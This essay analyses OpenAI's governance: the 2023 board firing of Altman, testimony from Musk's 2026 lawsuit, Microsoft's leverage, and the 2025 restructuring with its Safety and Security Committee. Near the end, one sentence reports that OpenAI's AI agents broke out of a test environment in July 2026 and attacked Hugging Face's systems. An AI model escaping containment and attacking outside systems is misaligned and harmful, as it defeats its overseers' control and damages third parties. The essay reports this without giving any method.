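McCauley explained most clearly in her testimony why distrust mattered so much to this board. She said the nonprofit structure could resist investor pressure only if OpenAI's leaders kept the directors informed. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported her saying that "we had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". She said the board's concerns included lies, resistance to oversight and complaints from senior staff.

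Musk's lawyer named Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley as witnesses who had testified that Altman had lied to, misled or deceived them. Altman said he was not aware of their testimony but did not agree with it, according to The Mendocino Voice. The jury rejected Musk's claims because he had brought them too late, so it did not have to decide whose account of the firing was true.

In the testimony, trust and safety overlap most clearly over GPT-4 Turbo, a model OpenAI released in November 2023. Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal department had cleared the model to skip its internal safety board. Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*, reported that she answered "no" when a lawyer asked whether he had been telling the truth. Farrow and Marantz found the same episode in Sutskever's memos. Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, then the company's general counsel, who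 replied that he was "confused where sam got that impression". An OpenAI representative told Farrow and Marantz that the matter was "not a big deal".

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified for Musk's side as an expert on nonprofits. He told the jury that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Musk's side paid him, and he was assuming that its lawyers could prove the facts, but his reasoning is sound. A safety review can't protect anyone if executives talk their colleagues out of holding it, and part-time directors depend on the chief executive to tell them whether the reviews took place. If Altman misled people about those reviews, the board's distrust of him was itself a safety problem, even if nobody disagreed about how dangerous GPT-4 was.

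Murati agreed with many of the directors' facts but opposed their decision. She testified that Altman said "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She described her criticism as entirely about management. But she had wanted him to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors to justify their decision more fully, because she thought OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart".

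## Whether a nonprofit board can control a company that depends on investors

The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and nobody had the legal power to overrule them, yet they gave way within five days. OpenAI survived because they did. Many readers will conclude from Duhigg's story that a nonprofit board can't control a company like OpenAI, though he never argues this himself.

Microsoft's executives drew a different conclusion. "That's a huge validation for the system we've put in place," one of them told Duhigg, adding that OpenAI's staff had been ready to choose Microsoft because they knew it was the safest place for their work. The executive was treating Microsoft's victory as evidence that it was right. Hundreds of people were willing to follow Altman to a company that had promised to match their pay. That is good evidence of Altman's popularity, but it has little bearing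 on whether Microsoft builds AI more safely than anyone else.

### Three explanations of the defeat

People inside Microsoft thought that these particular directors had acted badly, and there is plenty of evidence for this. The directors took Murati's promise to keep quiet about the firing as a sign that she agreed, or at least would not fight them. They expected the other employees to accept the decision too. Once the firing became world news, a person familiar with their thinking told Duhigg, the directors "had limited bandwidth to engage with anyone, including Microsoft". On this view, a nonprofit board can work well enough if its members are experienced.

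In *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board*, published in The Economist, Toner and McCauley (2024) wrote that they had joined the board "cautiously optimistic" that OpenAI's structure could be a model for others. They had come to believe that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives", and that governments had to regulate. They argued that if any company could have governed itself, it would have been OpenAI.

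One company's failure is weak evidence for a rule about all companies. The two former directors had also just lost, which gave them an obvious reason to favour an explanation in which no board could have succeeded. But the new board's reply in the same magazine defended Altman and hardly addressed their argument, leaving open whether any board could dismiss a chief executive whom investors and staff wanted to keep. *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (Kachwala, 2024) reports that the new directors cited the WilmerHale review and said that in six months of almost daily contact they had found Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues". They also agreed that AI needs effective regulation.

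Mitchell, the AI ethics researcher, told Duhigg that the board "was literally doing its job". In its announcement, which Fan and Nguyen quote in a law-review article on the crisis, the board had similarly said that Altman's lack of candour was "hindering its ability to exercise its responsibilities". Mitchell's point is about whether the directors were right to act, so it fits either account of why they lost.

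She also predicted that Altman's return would discourage people from speaking out inside their companies, which is hard to check. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that Leike resigned in May 2024 and publicly accused OpenAI of neglecting safety, but that few colleagues followed. One reason was an exit agreement under which former employees could lose their vested equity if they criticised the company. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken anyone's equity back and that the clause should not have existed. At least one employee had signed such an agreement before the crisis, so Altman's return can't have been the original cause of the silence.

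OpenAI's next steps are better evidence that the board suffered for using its power. The Chronicle of Philanthropy describes how, after the crisis, the company began exploring structures that could weaken or eliminate the nonprofit's control. It had commercial reasons, since investors prefer ordinary shares to capped profits, but its leaders began looking for ways to remove the directors' greatest power after the directors had used it once.

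### Where the leverage came from

The nonprofit had few resources. According to GeekWire, Nadella testified that he knew of no full-time employees at the nonprofit before March 2026. The researchers, products and revenue were all in the for-profit arm, which depended on Microsoft for its computers and for billions of dollars that Microsoft had yet to pay. If Microsoft had withdrawn its support, the directors would have had no quick way to pay for computing power and nowhere else to run ChatGPT. Microsoft also had a licence to OpenAI's existing models, so it could have hired Altman's team and continued their work.

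Microsoft could credibly threaten to withhold the billions it had not yet paid OpenAI, but cutting OpenAI off would have hurt Microsoft too. Nadella called the investment a "one-way door", because Microsoft could not afford to build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself, and had diverted scarce computing power from its own AI teams. In an April 2022 email, he had worried that Microsoft would become the next IBM and OpenAI the next Microsoft. IBM had made Microsoft's fortune by using Microsoft's software in the first IBM personal computers. In November 2023, Microsoft was also in the middle of releasing the Copilots, which ran on OpenAI's models.

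Microsoft's job offer had removed most of the risk of resigning, so the employees could act on their threat to leave. They also held rights to a portion of OpenAI's future profits, usually called shares. The investment firm Thrive Capital was arranging to buy some of these at a price that reportedly valued the company at about $86 billion, and the firing put that sale in doubt. Employees who backed the board could lose a great deal, while signing the letter demanding Altman's return might save the sale, and they could go to Microsoft if the letter failed.

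The employees may have signed out of conviction as well as for money. Duhigg writes that their belief in Altman and in OpenAI's mission "bordered on the fanatical", and they accused the directors in their letter of lacking "competence, judgment and care for our mission". Their convictions and their finances both gave them reason to sign, so nobody can tell from the signatures which mattered more.

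If the directors had explained themselves, they might have divided the staff. But Murati, who knew the case against Altman better than almost anyone, still wanted him to stay. The directors' mistakes probably explain why they lost so quickly, but Toner and McCauley's argument about money better explains why they would have struggled even with a careful plan.

The departing directors still won some concessions. They held out for replacements they found acceptable and for an investigation, and Altman did not get his board seat back until 2024. In text messages about possible directors, which GeekWire examined after Nadella's testimony, Altman complained to Microsoft's executives about the three-person board he was about to accept: "it's bullshit but i want to save this". Nadella asked in reply whether he could call Summers that night.

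Musk's lawyers argued that the messages showed how much influence Microsoft had over a charity's board on which it had no formal role. Nadella answered that Altman had started the discussion. Both claims can be true. Microsoft could influence the choice of directors without having a right to choose them, because Altman was asking for its opinion while he negotiated the new board.

Duhigg reports that Microsoft's non-voting seat on the new board gave it more influence "without attracting regulatory scrutiny", but competition authorities in Britain, the European Union and the United States examined its partnership with OpenAI before Microsoft gave up the seat.

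### What the jury did not decide

Musk's lawsuit made these messages public, but it did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Musk accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves, and Microsoft of helping them. According to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), he summed up his case to the jurors by saying "it's not OK to steal a charity."

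In May 2026, the nine jurors in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI deliberated for less than two hours and answered only the first question on their form, which was about timing, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). They found that Musk had missed the deadline for suing, which Fortune (2026) gives as three years. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims. OpenAI therefore won without a finding on whether it had kept its promises to the public. Musk said he would appeal, The Decoder (2026) reported.

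### The structure since October 2025

By the time of the trial, OpenAI had replaced the structure that the jury heard about. In December 2024 the company proposed ending the nonprofit's control of the business. It dropped that plan in May 2025 after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and completed a compromise that October. The for-profit arm became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received about 26% of the company. Microsoft holds about 27%, and its returns are no longer capped.

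The Foundation's control comes from a special share called Class N stock, not from its 26% stake, which would not normally be enough. Under OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), the Foundation has the sole power to appoint the company's directors for as long as it holds this stock. It can also remove them, although Not For Private Gain, the coalition behind the 2025 open letter, points out that this right is not exclusive. Orson Aguilar and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, note that the Foundation could therefore sell its entire 26% and still choose the board. Aguilar and Bracy belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of nonprofit, labour and philanthropic groups.

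OpenAI defends the arrangement by arguing that the nonprofit now has both firm control and money. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) put the Foundation's stake at about $130 billion and called the Foundation one of the best-resourced philanthropic organisations ever. By the end of 2025, the Foundation's shares and its rights to further shares were worth about $167 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). In 2023, by contrast, the directors controlled a charity with almost nothing to spend.

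But nearly all of the money is in the company that the Foundation is supposed to restrain. The shares alone were worth about $140 billion. If the Foundation blocked an important model and the company's value fell by a tenth, it would lose $14 billion of its own wealth, which it could otherwise have spent on its charitable work. Its grants in 2025 came to about $41 million, or roughly 25 cents for every $1,000 it held at the end of the year. (It had received the new stake only in late October.)

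Microsoft has less leverage over OpenAI than it did in 2023. A 2026 amendment to their partnership made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and lets OpenAI sell its products through any cloud provider, so a future board that angered Microsoft could turn to other companies.

The most useful new power belongs to the Safety and Security Committee, part of the Foundation's board. It can require changes to safety procedures and halt a model's release even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. On safety and security questions, the company's directors also "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders", according to Delaware's wording, quoted in Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. Not For Private Gain (2026) calls this rule the most important of the 20 concessions the two states obtained.

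A committee that delays one model is far less likely to provoke a mass resignation than a board that dismisses the chief executive, so it can act more often. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, told KPBS (2025) that the committee is meant to have a "pretty active role" under the deal.

To play that role, the committee's members have to know what is happening inside the company. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, explains that an internal advisory group assesses each model's risks, and Altman or someone he designates decides whether it is safe enough to release. The committee can step in, but much of its information comes from the people it is checking. The previous directors complained of this problem. Ellen Aprill, an emerita law professor at Loyola Law School who studies nonprofits, told Stokel-Walker that "it's really hard to know how well a company is governed"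 when the company has to make so little public. Outsiders may not learn whether the committee has ever used its power, or whether executives listen to it.

### The same people on two boards

Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. According to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the state required the Foundation to have, within a year, at least two directors who don't sit on the company's board, including the committee's chair. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee and was one of the two. In September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, the Foundation appointed the other, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI. He attends the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer.

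The *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), compiled by critics, called this the bare minimum. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. They include David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the custody bank BNY, who joined both boards in July 2026. If a simple majority can still decide, replacing the company's leadership would take six votes, and at least four would have to come from directors who also sit on the company board that appointed those leaders.

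Some directors have other business ties to OpenAI. According to the *Report Card*, Altman and D'Angelo own stakes in Cerebras, a chip maker that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the restructuring. Taylor, who chairs both boards, also runs Sierra, an AI company that partners with OpenAI. These ties give them more reasons to hesitate before putting safety ahead of profit than the outside directors of 2023 had, though they don't prove that the directors would choose profit.

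The overlap has some merit, because directors who attend the company's own board meetings should hear about its products sooner than Toner and McCauley heard about ChatGPT. Christiano's position is a sensible compromise, since he can listen without owing shareholders a duty, but two such directors can't outvote the other nine.

Aprill's assessment falls between OpenAI's and the critics'. She thinks the settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants with little control over the business. But she worries about directors who serve on both boards, because "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

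In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The power to halt a release is of little use against harm that a model does during testing. The committee can demand stronger safeguards for testing too, but only if it has enough staff and expertise to know what to ask for, and the critics doubt that it does.

Anthropic has tried to separate the roles more sharply. A trust, designed for five trustees with no financial interest in the company, can appoint and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the choice of the other three directors. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, so the trustees have not yet shown whether they would defy public shareholders.

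OpenAI may face the same test soon. It has filed initial paperwork for a share offering, and in July 2026 it was considering a listing as early as 2027, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*. EyesOnOpenAI wants the US Securities and Exchange Commission to pause the offering or attach conditions until OpenAI fully discloses the risks of its unusual governance. A listing would also let employees sell their shares on the market rather than depend on a single private sale as they did in 2023. But those shares could lose value the same day if the Foundation blocked a model or dismissed the chief executive.
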